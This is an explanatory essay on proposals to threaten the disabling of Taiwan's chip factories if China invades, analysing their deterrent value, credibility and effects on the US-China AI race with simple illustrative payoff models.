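# Threats to disable chip factories and their effect on stability in an AI race

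## Chip factories, AI computing power and what denial means

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced computer chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Since 2021, scholars, officials and companies have proposed disabling those factories if China invades, or have threatened or hinted that it would happen. Such a statement, public or implied, is a denial threat. Supporters hope these threats will make China see less to gain from invading. Critics fear they could hasten a war or wreck an industry that most of the world depends on. Artificial intelligence has raised the stakes, because developers train and run AI systems on these chips and officials in Washington increasingly describe AI as a race with China.

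### How an AI chip gets made

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, turns thin discs of silicon (wafers) into chips. Its machines lay a film of material on the wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch away part of the film, and repeat the cycle through hundreds of steps over several months. Each finished chip holds billions of tiny switches and the wiring between them. Engineers class fabs by "process node", a label such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometers. The number no longer matches the size of any particular part of the chip, but chips made at smaller nodes generally do more computing with the same electricity.

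Few companies both design and manufacture chips. The American firm Intel long made its own designs in its own fabs. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, is a foundry, meaning it manufactures chips to other companies' designs. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), a study from the American research organization RAND, credits TSMC's dominance to this model, good management and direct support from Taiwan's government. It adds that fabs need so much capital that investors seeking quick returns stayed away.

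Nvidia, an American company, designs its AI chips, and TSMC prints the designs onto wafers, mostly in Taiwan. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron, supply high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory on a single base, a step known as advanced packaging. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

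Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in its *AI Chip Components* data set that TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 and 5 nanometers and controls essentially all CoWoS packaging capacity. Processor wafers, packaging and memory have all been scarce since 2023. Epoch AI also found that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. An attacker could therefore stop most of the supply of AI chips by disabling Taiwan's packaging lines, even if every fab there were left standing. In August 2025, even chips from TSMC's new plant in Arizona had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, an article by two Washington think-tank researchers (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025).

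AI developers care about chip factories because they need compute, the computing power used to train and run their models. Taiwanese firms produce more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026), and no other company makes frontier AI chips on TSMC's scale. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that almost every AI firm works with his company. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of its revenue that quarter, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If production in Taiwan stopped, data centers could keep running the chips they already own, but developers would lose the new chips they count on for each larger generation of models.

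Fabs print chip patterns at the smallest nodes with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows finer lines than older machines can draw. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it can reportedly shut down the ones in Taiwan remotely.

The United States uses export controls to keep advanced AI chips and the most capable chipmaking tools out of China. The Biden administration imposed the main controls and the Trump administration has relaxed some of them, though CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on AI chips in November 2026. Chinese firms are short of computing power, and the head of Huawei's cloud business conceded in 2024 that China's supply was limited.

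### The silicon shield and the standoff over Taiwan

The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects Taiwan from attack. The phrase covers two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that Beijing would hesitate to start a war that stopped chip production, because China's own industry needs the chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick use this version when they argue that export controls are weakening the shield, since a country that cannot buy the best chips loses less when production ends. The second is that the United States might feel compelled to defend an island it cannot do without. Goldstein (2026) uses the phrase in this sense in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, and objects that protecting TSMC's plants is not a good reason for Americans to fight a nuclear power. Export controls do not weaken this second version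 of the shield, but new fabs in the United States might.

China's claim to Taiwan dates from the civil war that ended in 1949, when the defeated Nationalist government moved there, and Xi Jinping has not renounced force (Chew, *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*, 2026). Xi has ordered the Chinese military to be able to invade by 2027, but this does not prove that he has decided to attack. American law obliges Washington to help Taiwan defend itself, but the government officially will not say whether it would intervene, a policy called "strategic ambiguity" (ABC News, *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*, 2026). The policy has become more ambiguous in 2026. In May, President Trump called a stalled $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip" with China. The package still awaited his approval on November 19, when Xi told him in Shenzhen that Washington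 must keep doing the right thing on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence" in relations (ABC News, *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan*, 2026). China's state news agency reported that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan independence (Outlook India, *Trump Xi Taiwan*, 2026). That is long-standing American wording, and weaker than the "oppose" that Xi wants. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes an "unstrategic ambiguity" in American commitments, but also advises against reading major change into passing events. Polls in Taiwan over five years have found the public split about evenly on whether American troops would come.

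### What counts as fab denial

Fab denial means making a chip factory, or fab, unusable to an enemy by means such as demolition, remote shutdown, evacuating the staff, cutting off supplies or military strikes. Several actors could do it, for different reasons. Taiwan could disable the fabs on its own soil to keep them from an invader, and the 2021 "Broken Nest" proposal calls for it to threaten to destroy them if invaded. A company such as TSMC or its supplier ASML could act alone or under orders. The United States could act to keep the fabs from China, with or without Taiwan's consent.

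China could also disable the fabs, even without a missile, to keep the chips from the United States. People often overlook this case because much of the discussion assumes that Beijing wants the fabs intact. Martin and colleagues built an exercise around a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan, and in the scenario where Taiwan resisted, the supply of the most advanced chips almost disappeared.

| Who acts | Easier to undo | Hard to undo |
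|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Cutting power or water; moving engineers away | Blowing up or smashing the equipment |
| A company | Locking machines remotely; halting service and spare parts | Erasing production data and software with no backup |
| United States | Banning exports of parts, materials and software; flying engineers out | Bombing or sabotaging the fabs |
| China | Quarantine or blockade | Missile strikes or sabotage |

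How easily a disabled fab can be restored depends on who is trying. A remote lock is a minor problem for the firm that holds the key, but could permanently disable the fab for an army that doesn't. Engineers who leave can come back, but presumably not to work for a captor. For whoever makes the threat, the best way to disable a fab is one that its friends can reverse and its enemy cannot. A threat to do something reversible is also easier to believe, because the side making it loses less by carrying it out. But Beijing may think it can wait out a reversible shutdown or find another way to get the fabs running.

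### Deterrence by denial is something else

"Denial" already had a settled meaning in military strategy, and the overlap causes confusion. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. The missiles, anti-drone weapons and air defenses in the stalled arms package would do this by making it harder for Chinese forces to reach and hold the island. Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an attack by threatening harm that would follow even if the attack succeeded, such as economic sanctions.

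Fab denial would not physically stop an invasion, and an invader could take all of Taiwan on schedule only to find the fabs inoperable. Threatening it is therefore mostly deterrence by punishment, since China would lose chips that it still buys and would share in the economic damage. Unlike sanctions, fab denial would also take away a prize the invader may have hoped for. The punishment is also unusual because it would fall on Taiwan and its friends as well as on China, which raises doubt about whether anyone would carry it out.

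### Striking first, for two different reasons

Preemption means striking first because an enemy's hostile act seems imminent. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Egypt's airfields in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops near the border, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. In a preventive attack, a government strikes now because it expects the balance of power to shift against it later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 fits this description, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon and Israeli leaders did not want to wait until it did.

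The difference matters for stability because the two fears have different remedies. A government's fear of an imminent act may fade if the other side visibly stands down, but its fear of a worsening trend will last unless the trend changes or the government stops believing in it.

### Three incentives

Denial threats could change an attacker's motives, and those of chip buyers, in three places.

The main purpose of a denial threat is to reduce the seizure incentive, the part of an attacker's motive that comes from hoping to capture working fabs. Nobody outside Beijing knows how large that incentive is. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain the primary factor in China's decisions about Taiwan, with chips and AI as an additional reason to act. If they are right, most of China's motive would remain even if Beijing fully believed a denial threat.

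China could have a preemptive or a preventive reason to attack early. If Chinese commanders thought that Taiwan or the United States was about to disable the fabs, they would have a preemptive reason to rush the sites first. The preventive reason comes from the AI race. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that Beijing may see American dependence on Taiwan as a shrinking opportunity, because cutting off Taiwan's chips would hurt American AI less once fabs elsewhere can replace them. In that scenario China gains from the fabs stopping, whether or not it captures them. A threat to disable them would then do little to deter China, and carrying it out might even give China part of what it wants.

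The United States, its allies and TSMC's customers have an incentive to build fabs outside Taiwan, because anyone who takes a denial threat seriously has to plan for a sudden end to Taiwan's supply. Onshoring, or building fabs at home, is the obvious protection, but it is slow. Martin and colleagues estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build enough capacity to replace Taiwan's, on optimistic assumptions about tools, permits and workers. Trump said in May that he would like all of Taiwan's chipmakers to come to America, but 郑 reported that TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six elsewhere.

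People disagree about whether moving some chip production out of Taiwan would make the island safer. Martin and colleagues argued that it would make the United States and its allies more willing to support Taiwan, because Chinese aggression would put fewer chips at risk. The American version of the silicon shield implies the opposite, since a country with its own fabs has one less reason to fight for Taiwan's.

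### Why the evidence is indirect

No government or company is known to have disabled a chip factory to keep it from an invader. The closest cases are Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian electronics plants, including the Kremniy El works in Bryansk, but Russia already controlled those plants, and they were far from the leading edge. So there is no record of how an invader responds to a threat to disable chip factories, or of whether those who make the threat carry it out. The evidence comes from theory, public statements, older cases of armies wrecking mines and oil fields, the engineering of chip factories, estimates of economic loss, studies of trade and war across many countries, war games, and the record of where companies have built factories.

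## Whether a threat to destroy the fabs deters an invasion

The best-known argument for a denial threat is *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published in *Parameters*, the quarterly of the US Army War College. It proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, and that the United States help make the threat believable. McKinney and Harris did not expect the threat to work alone, and made it one part of a plan for deterring China without an American promise to fight.

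### Why McKinney and Harris wanted an alternative to war

The case McKinney and Harris made in 2021 starts from their judgment that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if American forces intervened. American forces had been clearly superior when President Truman put the US Seventh Fleet between China and Taiwan in June 1950, and again when President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in the 1990s. But Clinton's success persuaded Chinese leaders to invest heavily in ballistic missiles that can hit ships. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy told McKinney and Harris that the military's goal was a successful invasion in 14 hours, and that it expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. One unnamed person's description of a goal is weak evidence of what Chinese forces can do.

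If McKinney and Harris are right about the military balance, an American threat of war could fail because Beijing might conclude that Washington would stay out, or that it would fight and lose. They argue that restoring America's old military advantage would mean an all-out arms race, which the United States could not easily win and which would damage the chances of a diplomatic settlement. A threat to bomb the Chinese mainland instead would be hard to believe, because China could hit back.

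McKinney and Harris also argued that waiting is becoming worse for China, because people in Taiwan identify less and less with the mainland and Chinese hawks suspect Washington of encouraging the shift. A government that expects to lose Taiwan for good by waiting has a reason to attack even if the attack would do it serious harm. McKinney and Harris therefore wanted both to make an invasion more damaging to China and to make restraint less damaging.

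### What the plan contains

The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no eggs can stay whole beneath a broken nest. McKinney and Harris wanted to make Taiwan "unwantable". They adapted the word from a 1975 conversation in which Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he would not take the island back at that time because it was full of counter-revolutionaries.

McKinney and Harris considered the chip factories the most effective target they could find. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, and TSMC was its most important supplier. If TSMC's plants stopped, China's high-tech industries would stall during the war and remain short of chips for years afterwards. They expected this to worry the Communist Party, because the Party's claim to rule rests partly on economic growth.

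Beijing would have to be certain that the destruction would follow. McKinney and Harris suggested a mechanism that would destroy the fabs automatically once someone confirmed an invasion, but they offered no design and did not say who would confirm it. Taiwan's leaders would also announce in advance that they would never let the industry fall to an adversary. The United States and its allies would publicly offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and plan with Taipei to evacuate them quickly. In a podcast recorded that December, McKinney explained that skilled staff are essential to rebuilding the machines, which would take time. Evacuation would therefore keep the engineers from China and give Taiwan's friends the staff they would need to rebuild.

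Sweden made a similar threat about its iron ore mines in the Second World War, which McKinney and Harris cite as a precedent. They go further by suggesting that Taiwan also publish plans to hit chip plants on the Chinese mainland with missiles. They also propose anti-ship missiles and sea mines for Taiwan, preparations for guerrilla resistance, an American-led ban on chip exports to China, and a signal that Japan, South Korea and Australia could build nuclear weapons if Taiwan fell. They wrote that no single punishment would be enough, and McKinney said in the podcast that losing the chip industry alone was unlikely to deter an invasion. In a May 2022 piece for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, Harris added that Taiwan and its neighbors should do most of the work of deterring China, since they have the most at stake.

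The other half of the plan is to reassure Beijing. The United States would restate that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that it has no plans to support independence, while still opposing any use of force. Because the plan would depend less on American forces, the United States could keep fewer of them near Taiwan, which might reduce the risk of a war by miscalculation. McKinney and Harris warned against doing this before the threat was credible, since Beijing might see a chance to attack. They also conceded that their plan accepts that China can take the island and requires Taiwan to prepare to wreck its own infrastructure. This would do great damage to Taiwan, but they argued that a war between two nuclear powers would do far more.

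### Punishment and denial in Snyder's terms

McKinney and Harris were asking Washington to move from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment. The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in a 1959 monograph on keeping the Soviet Union out of Western Europe. The Japanese air force officer Aihito Yamashita explains the difference in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. A defender relying on denial threatens fairly modest damage, much less than one relying on punishment, but is more likely to follow through because it would be resisting the attack anyway. An attacker can also estimate the damage from denial more easily.

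Yamashita adds a formula from another American political scientist, Alexander George. Deterrence tends to succeed when r(C + R) > (1 − r)B, where r is the chance that the defender retaliates, C and R are the costs and damage the attacker would then suffer, and B is what the attacker gains if the defender does not. A threat of enormous damage can still fail if r is small enough.

Snyder had nuclear retaliation in mind, where the defender hesitates because the attacker can strike back with nuclear weapons. Taiwan would hesitate because the damage would fall on its own property. In George's formula, the attacker also benefits only if the defender fails to retaliate. Under the broken nest plan, China would hold the island whether or not the fabs survived, so its political gain has to be counted separately from the fabs.

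### A worked example

Suppose that China invades if

U + pF − (1 − p)L − C > 0

U is China's political gain from taking Taiwan. F is the value of working fabs, and p is the chance of capturing them intact. L is China's loss if it can no longer get the chips it now buys from Taiwan, and C is the cost of the war. Waiting has a value of zero. The units are arbitrary, and nobody has measured any of these quantities.

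Suppose U = 60, F = 40, C = 80 and L = 0, which assumes that China buys nothing from Taiwan's fabs. If Beijing believes it has a 60 percent chance of capturing the fabs, the sum is 60 + 24 − 80 = +4, and China invades. If a denial threat lowers Beijing's estimate to 10 percent, the sum is 60 + 4 − 80 = −16, and China waits.

If China does depend on Taiwan's chips, so that L = 20, the sum at p = 0.6 is 60 + 24 − 8 − 80 = −4, and China does not invade even without a threat. This is the first version of the silicon shield. If instead L = 0 and the political gain is much larger, with U = 100, China invades whether or not it believes the threat.

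| Political gain (U) | Loss of chips (L) | Threat not believed (p = 0.6) | Threat believed (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | +4, invades | −16, waits |
| 60 | 20 | −4, waits | −34, waits |
| 85 | 20 | +21, invades | −9, waits |
| 85 | 0 | +29, invades | +9, invades |
| 100 | 0 | +44, invades | +24, invades |

The formula can also be written as U − L − C + p(F + L), so a threat that lowers p reduces the total by F + L times the fall in p. Here p falls by 0.5, so a threat that China believes takes away 20 units when L is zero and 30 when L is 20. The threat changes China's decision only if the total was above zero beforehand and by less than that amount. It makes no difference if China was not going to invade anyway, or if it wants the island badly enough to invade despite the threat.

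### What export controls do to the sum

*Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) argued, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did, that American export controls reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chips stopped, which lowers L in the example. If China fails to develop substitutes, it may also come to see Taiwan's fabs as its only way to get ahead in computing, which raises F. McKinney concluded that the controls make a denial threat more necessary, and doubted that advocates of the controls understood this.

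The first two rows of the table support the claim that the threat becomes more necessary. At U = 60, China waits when L is 20, but when L is 0 it invades unless a threat deters it. Lowering L also weakens the threat. At U = 85, a believed threat deters China when L is 20 but not when L is 0. McKinney recognized this, writing that export controls would in time reduce the West's ability to use China's dependence against it. A higher F strengthens the threat because China has more to lose if the fabs are destroyed.

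Since he wrote, the Trump administration has relaxed some chip controls, which should have raised L, and the new restrictions of November 2026 should lower it. Nobody can say how large either effect is. The example can't show that export controls are a mistake, because it leaves out their purpose of slowing China's progress in AI and military technology.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

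McKinney and Harris point out that Taiwan would never have to carry out a threat that Beijing believes. But Beijing will consider what Taiwan would do if the threat failed to prevent an invasion, and Taiwan would have good reason to hold back both in the first hours and after a defeat. In the first hours, its government might still hope to win, and it would be destroying the core of an industry that the Stimson Center puts at about 20 percent of the island's economy. If the island were already lost, destroying the fabs would not win it back and would most hurt the Taiwanese living under occupation. A defeated government might also prefer to trade intact fabs for better terms.

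*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, in The National Interest, objects that deterrence normally threatens the enemy's assets, while this plan threatens Taiwan's own. It also warns that Taiwan's military would need advanced chips to keep making missiles. The fabs could contribute little to a short war, though, because a chip takes months to make.

McKinney knew that the threat would hurt Taiwan as well as China, and took the idea partly from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*. In the novel, Earth can deter an alien invasion by threatening to reveal the location of both worlds to the rest of the universe, which would doom both. McKinney says the difficulty is making anyone believe such a threat.

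An automatic trigger is meant to take the decision to destroy the fabs away from leaders who might lose their nerve. American troops in Cold War Europe served a similar purpose, since a Soviet attack that killed them would have made it much harder for Washington to stay out. But Beijing will expect Taiwan's leaders to switch the trigger off if they can, and if they can't, a false alarm could destroy the country's most important industry in peacetime. The trigger's designers would also have to decide beforehand whether a blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island counts as an invasion, since China could start with either.

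McKinney and Harris also wanted Taiwan's leaders to commit themselves in public, citing the political scientist James Fearon's 1994 argument that leaders who back down from a public threat lose support at home. This works when voters can punish the leader afterwards, but it is much weaker here because Taiwan's voters may have no say after a conquest, and many of them would probably be relieved if the government had left the fabs alone.

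ASML could make the threat instead, by shutting down the EUV machines remotely. By 2024 McKinney had come to favor this method, which could disable all the machines almost at once and would be harder to set off by accident. He thought that involving ASML and the Dutch government made the threat more credible, presumably because they would not be destroying their own country's industry. But the shutdown signal has to reach Taiwan, and only 15 fiber-optic cables connect the island to the internet. McKinney warned that China might cut them before invading, and he thought Taiwan's satellite service at the time was an inadequate backup.

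The United States might be more willing than Taiwan to destroy the fabs, since Americans would not live beside the ruins. Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later nominated as undersecretary of defense for policy, wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane" to let China have TSMC untouched, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be destroyed if China invades Taiwan*. But American strikes would defeat the purpose of the broken nest plan. McKinney and Harris wrote that the plan depends on Washington avoiding anything Beijing would interpret as an act of war, and McKinney has since stressed that they never meant the United States to act on its own.

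The threat can deter Beijing even if Beijing is not sure that it will be carried out. Let q be Beijing's estimate of the chance that the fabs are destroyed. If they are, p is 0.1, and otherwise it stays at 0.6. In the first row of the table, China's sum becomes 4 − 20q, so any q above 0.2 deters it. With a slightly larger political gain of U = 70, the sum becomes 14 − 20q, and q has to exceed 0.7. A doubtful threat can therefore deter China if it was close to indifferent, but if its motive is slightly stronger, it has to find the threat quite convincing. McKinney and Harris wanted Beijing to "absolutely believe" the threat, which is more than is needed in this example and probably more than Taiwan could achieve.

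### China wanted Taiwan before there were chips

The most common objection is that China's claim to Taiwan has nothing to do with semiconductors. David Sacks (not the investor who advised Trump on AI) made this objection in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (May 2023), writing that China would be just as determined to control Taiwan if the island were poor and agrarian. If Beijing uses force, it will already have accepted the economic costs, so the prospect of gaining or losing TSMC is unlikely to change its decision. His argument corresponds to the last row of the example, where U is so large that the fabs don't affect the decision.

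McKinney replies that this misunderstands deterrence, since China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has not invaded, because the costs exceeded the benefits. For about 25 of those years, the chip industry has been among those costs and benefits. The first part of the reply is persuasive, because a government that ignored costs would probably have attacked by now. But China's concern about the cost of war does not show that it cares much about chips. As evidence that it does, McKinney cites two Chinese writers. Chen Wenling, an economist who once worked for China's cabinet, called in 2022 for seizing TSMC to secure China's industry, and the columnist Chen Feng described Taiwan's chip sector as a possible springboard for China's economy. Neither writer makes decisions about war, and McKinney accepts that these examples do not settle the matter.

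Roger Cliff, who studies the Chinese military, takes the objection further in a War College podcast that shares the article's title, *Broken Nest* (Cliff 2022). He says that McKinney and Harris treat China as a single rational person weighing material losses, whereas leaders in Beijing care first about staying in power and have staked their legitimacy partly on recovering lost territory. China already had nearly all the material benefits of unification through trade, travel and investment, so its gains would be mostly symbolic, and outsiders cannot calculate how much a leader would sacrifice for them. He thinks that if China seemed about to lose Taiwan permanently, its leaders would accept almost any losses to prevent it.

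If that is correct, the value of waiting could fall far below the zero assumed in the example, and then no threat to the fabs would be enough. Reassuring Beijing that it is not about to lose Taiwan would matter more than threatening greater losses from an attack. Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024) agree in *Scared Strait* that deterrence requires both threats and assurances, though they criticize three scholars who say that Washington and Taipei offer too few assurances. But the reassurances in the broken nest plan add little, since according to Cliff they were already American policy when the article appeared.

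### The harm to everyone else

In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, told a conference that one idea being discussed was to warn China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, immediately objected. According to Taiwan News, she said the destruction would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year and halt manufacturing worldwide.

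McKinney answers that an invasion would already have done enormous damage to Taiwan and the world economy. He adds that Flournoy's objection implies that other countries would buy chips from occupied Taiwan, since the surviving fabs would not help them otherwise. A government that admits it would buy those chips is telling Beijing that it would forgive the conquest.

McKinney's first answer is reasonable for the war itself, because fabs could hardly run normally during an invasion and much of the loss would occur whether or not anyone blew them up. But it does not cover the years after the war, when intact fabs might return to work under some settlement and demolished ones could not. McKinney quotes two American scholars, Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson, who worried that destroying the fabs would lock in the worst outcome, and he replies that locking it in is the purpose.

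Harm on the scale of Flournoy's figure also gives Taiwan's friends a reason to stop Taiwan from carrying out the threat, a point McKinney does not address. Beijing could expect Washington, Tokyo and the fabs' customers to press Taiwan to leave the factories alone, which would lower q. McKinney said in the 2021 podcast that China would bear most of the cost, but he gave no estimate to support this.

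### Whether the threat is needed

Sacks mainly argues that China could not use the fabs anyway, because they need constant supplies, service and replacement parts from American and allied firms. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make tools that nobody else can replace, and Washington could forbid them to support a captured plant. By this argument, p in the example is already near 0.1, so a threat to blow up the fabs can hardly lower it further.

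McKinney thinks such statements come close to inviting China to seize TSMC. Chinese engineers surprised many observers by how much they achieved with older lithography machines, and he expects they would eventually get captured fabs working well enough. Deterrence depends on what Chinese leaders believe the chance of that to be, whatever the engineering shows. If they believe p is 0.6 when it is really 0.1, they may invade for fabs they will probably never be able to run.

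The two positions overlap, because a public promise to cut off parts and service is also a denial threat. Sacks's plan would carry it out after a conquest instead of during one. The positions differ mainly in whether the damage could be undone. Sacks's plan also would not require Taiwan to damage its own fabs.

That advantage matters because of his other complaint, that talk of destroying the fabs helps Chinese propaganda. In early 2023 Chinese state media promoted the story that Washington had a plan to destroy Taiwan, and China's foreign minister repeated it. Sacks fears that Taiwanese people will come to see the United States as an unreliable partner and lose the will to resist. McKinney blames a disinformation campaign that almost always left out the condition that China would have to invade first. He is right that the condition was left out, but the threat still gave the campaign its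 material, and any future threat would do the same.

A threat to destroy the fabs could demoralize Taiwan's defenders enough to outweigh its deterrent effect. In the first row of the table, if China believes the threat, invading is 16 units worse for it than not invading. If the threat also demoralized the defenders and reduced China's losses from the war by more than 16 units, it would no longer deter an invasion. This risk is especially serious for McKinney and Harris's strategy, which relies on a population willing to wage guerrilla war.

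### Whether the effect is too small to matter

Eric Chan, who works for the US Air Force, replied to the article in *Parameters* in 2022. Cliff summarizes his three criticisms. First, China had been building up its forces for 25 years while the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, so Washington would not be starting an arms race by trying to keep pace. Second, polls showed that most people in Taiwan favored the status quo, so China was losing nothing by waiting and did not need the reassurances. Third, destroying the chip industry would add little to the economic damage of any war over Taiwan.

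The last criticism, which Cliff accepts, is that the threat would add little to the losses China would already face from a war. China's exports to the United States and Japan were worth more than 600 billion dollars a year, nearly 5 percent of its economy, and a war would probably end most of that trade. Other countries might also impose embargoes. In the example, Chan would say that F and L are tiny compared with C. If F were 4 instead of 40 and L were zero, a believed threat would take only 2 units from China's sum, which would change Beijing's decision only if it were almost exactly undecided.

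In his 2024 article, McKinney accepts that the improvement is "on the margin" and hard to measure. He could still reply that decisions depend on total losses, and that several marginal losses may together be enough to deter. In ChinaTalk's interview *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, McKinney and Harris similarly prefer to think about separate "deterrents" instead of deterrence in general. They give the example of Taiwan's air force, which shot down Chinese planes in 1958 at a ratio of about 30 to 4. Chan and Cliff were also speaking before the AI boom began in late 2022. F is presumably larger now, though it would have to be much larger to rival the loss of China's foreign trade.

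Chan's alternative is to show that the United States can destroy an invasion force and then wear down the rest of China's military. Cliff rejects the second part as a dangerous escalation, but agrees that the main effort should be to make an invasion fail. He also disputes the premise of the broken nest plan. He concluded in a 2015 book on the Chinese military that China could not conquer Taiwan in the near term, and in 2022 he still thought that the United States could preserve its advantage by concentrating on key capabilities, without an all-out arms race. He thinks punishment is worth adding, because anything that makes an attack more harmful to China helps, but that it would be foolish to rely on it.

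Taiwan might rely on its fabs to deter China anyway. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) suggests that belief in the silicon shield has probably contributed to Taiwan's low defense spending, which was around 2 percent of GDP when *Broken Nest* appeared. McKinney wanted Taiwan to double that spending, but a government that believed its fabs were already deterring China might find the increase harder to justify to voters.

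## Why an AI race can reward destroying fabs or striking early

Governments in an AI race care about their position relative to rivals as well as their own gains and losses, so one government can benefit from an event that harms both it and a rival, if the rival is harmed more. Because of export controls, American AI companies use far more of Taiwan's best chips than Chinese companies can. China might therefore gain from the loss of Taiwan's fabs, in which case a threat to disable them would not deter it from invading.

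In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set the West back in AI far more than China. The West has no other source of high-end AI chips, while China spends about as much on chipmaking each year as the United States set aside in the entire CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American fabs. They think an invasion could even give China a decisive lead in AI. They use this to argue for building fabs in the West, and do not predict that China will invade in order to cut off the chips.

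### An illustrative example

Suppose the United States starts with 200 units of compute and adds 100 a year, 90 of them from Taiwan. China starts with 30 and adds 15 a year, only 1 of them from Taiwan. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and the example assumes that chips never wear out. The table shows where each country stands after three years if Taiwan's fabs keep running, if they stop at the start, and if they stop when new factories elsewhere have already halved American dependence on Taiwan.

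| Taiwan's fabs | US compute | Chinese compute | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 500 | 75 | 6.7 |
| Stop | 230 | 72 | 3.2 |
| Stop, with US dependence halved | 365 | 72 | 5.1 |

Stopping the fabs leaves China with 3 fewer units of compute than it would have had and the United States with 270 fewer. The ratio of American to Chinese compute falls by about half. The difference between them would have grown from 170 units to 425, but instead it shrinks to 158. Nobody knows how either measure translates into military or economic power.

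The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hendrycks and colleagues draw, because the United States still has more than three times as much compute as China. To catch up in three years, China would have to add about 67 units a year from its own fabs instead of 14. A decisive Chinese lead would therefore require China's chip industry to grow very fast while the West failed to replace Taiwan's.

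### How the race weakens a denial threat

The race adds a term, R, to the earlier deterrence sum. R is the value to China of cutting off the American chip supply. It does not depend on p, the chance of capturing working fabs, because the United States loses the chips whether China captures the fabs or someone destroys them. In the first row of the earlier table, Beijing believed the denial threat, which lowered China's sum to −16, so China waited. If R is 20, the sum becomes +4, and China invades even though it expects the fabs to be destroyed.

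China could also strike the fabs with missiles instead of invading. It would get R, though not the island or the fabs, and would probably lose less than in a landing. A threat to destroy the fabs cannot deter such a strike, because destroying them is its purpose.

The race makes the threat more credible when Washington issues it. Suppose China captured all the fabs in the example and ran them at full output, which it may well be unable to do. It would add 105 units a year and have 345 after three years, against 230 for the United States, a US-to-Chinese ratio of 0.7. If the fabs were disabled, the ratio would be 3.2. Once China was certain to capture the fabs, Washington would much prefer to see them disabled, so Beijing has good reason to expect it to carry out the threat. That expectation could deter a government that wants working fabs, but it would do little to deter one that mainly wants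 to stop the supply of chips.

### A window that closes

Technology analyst Ben Thompson explained why this could make China hurry in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in his newsletter Stratechery in February 2025. He argued that American restrictions weakened the silicon shield by pushing China toward its own suppliers, such as the foundry SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, while the American AI industry came to depend completely on TSMC.

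Thompson also thinks that China has held back partly because its military and industrial advantages grow the longer it waits. If the United States were about to develop AI with real military value while China was cut off from the chips, waiting would no longer be the cautious choice. In January 2026, he wrote in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be "taking TSMC off of the board", which missiles could do without an invasion.

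Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to be able to do without Taiwan's chip industry to any real extent before 2030, so the shrinking opportunity they describe would last at least until then. They also point to several dates close to the 2027 deadline that Xi set for his military. The Communist Party will hold a congress in late 2027 that may be Xi's last as leader, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028. Some heads of American AI companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities across most tasks, around the same time.

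The example can show how such a window closes. Let D be the number of units the United States gets from Taiwan each year. If the fabs stop, the United States has 500 − 3D units after three years and China has 72. China's gain is the fall in the American lead:

500/75 − (500 − 3D)/72 ≈ D/24 − 0.28

| US units a year from Taiwan (D) | Fall in the US-to-China ratio if the fabs stop |
|---|---|
| 90 | 3.5 |
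| 75 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 2.2 |
| 45 | 1.6 |
| 7 | about 0 |

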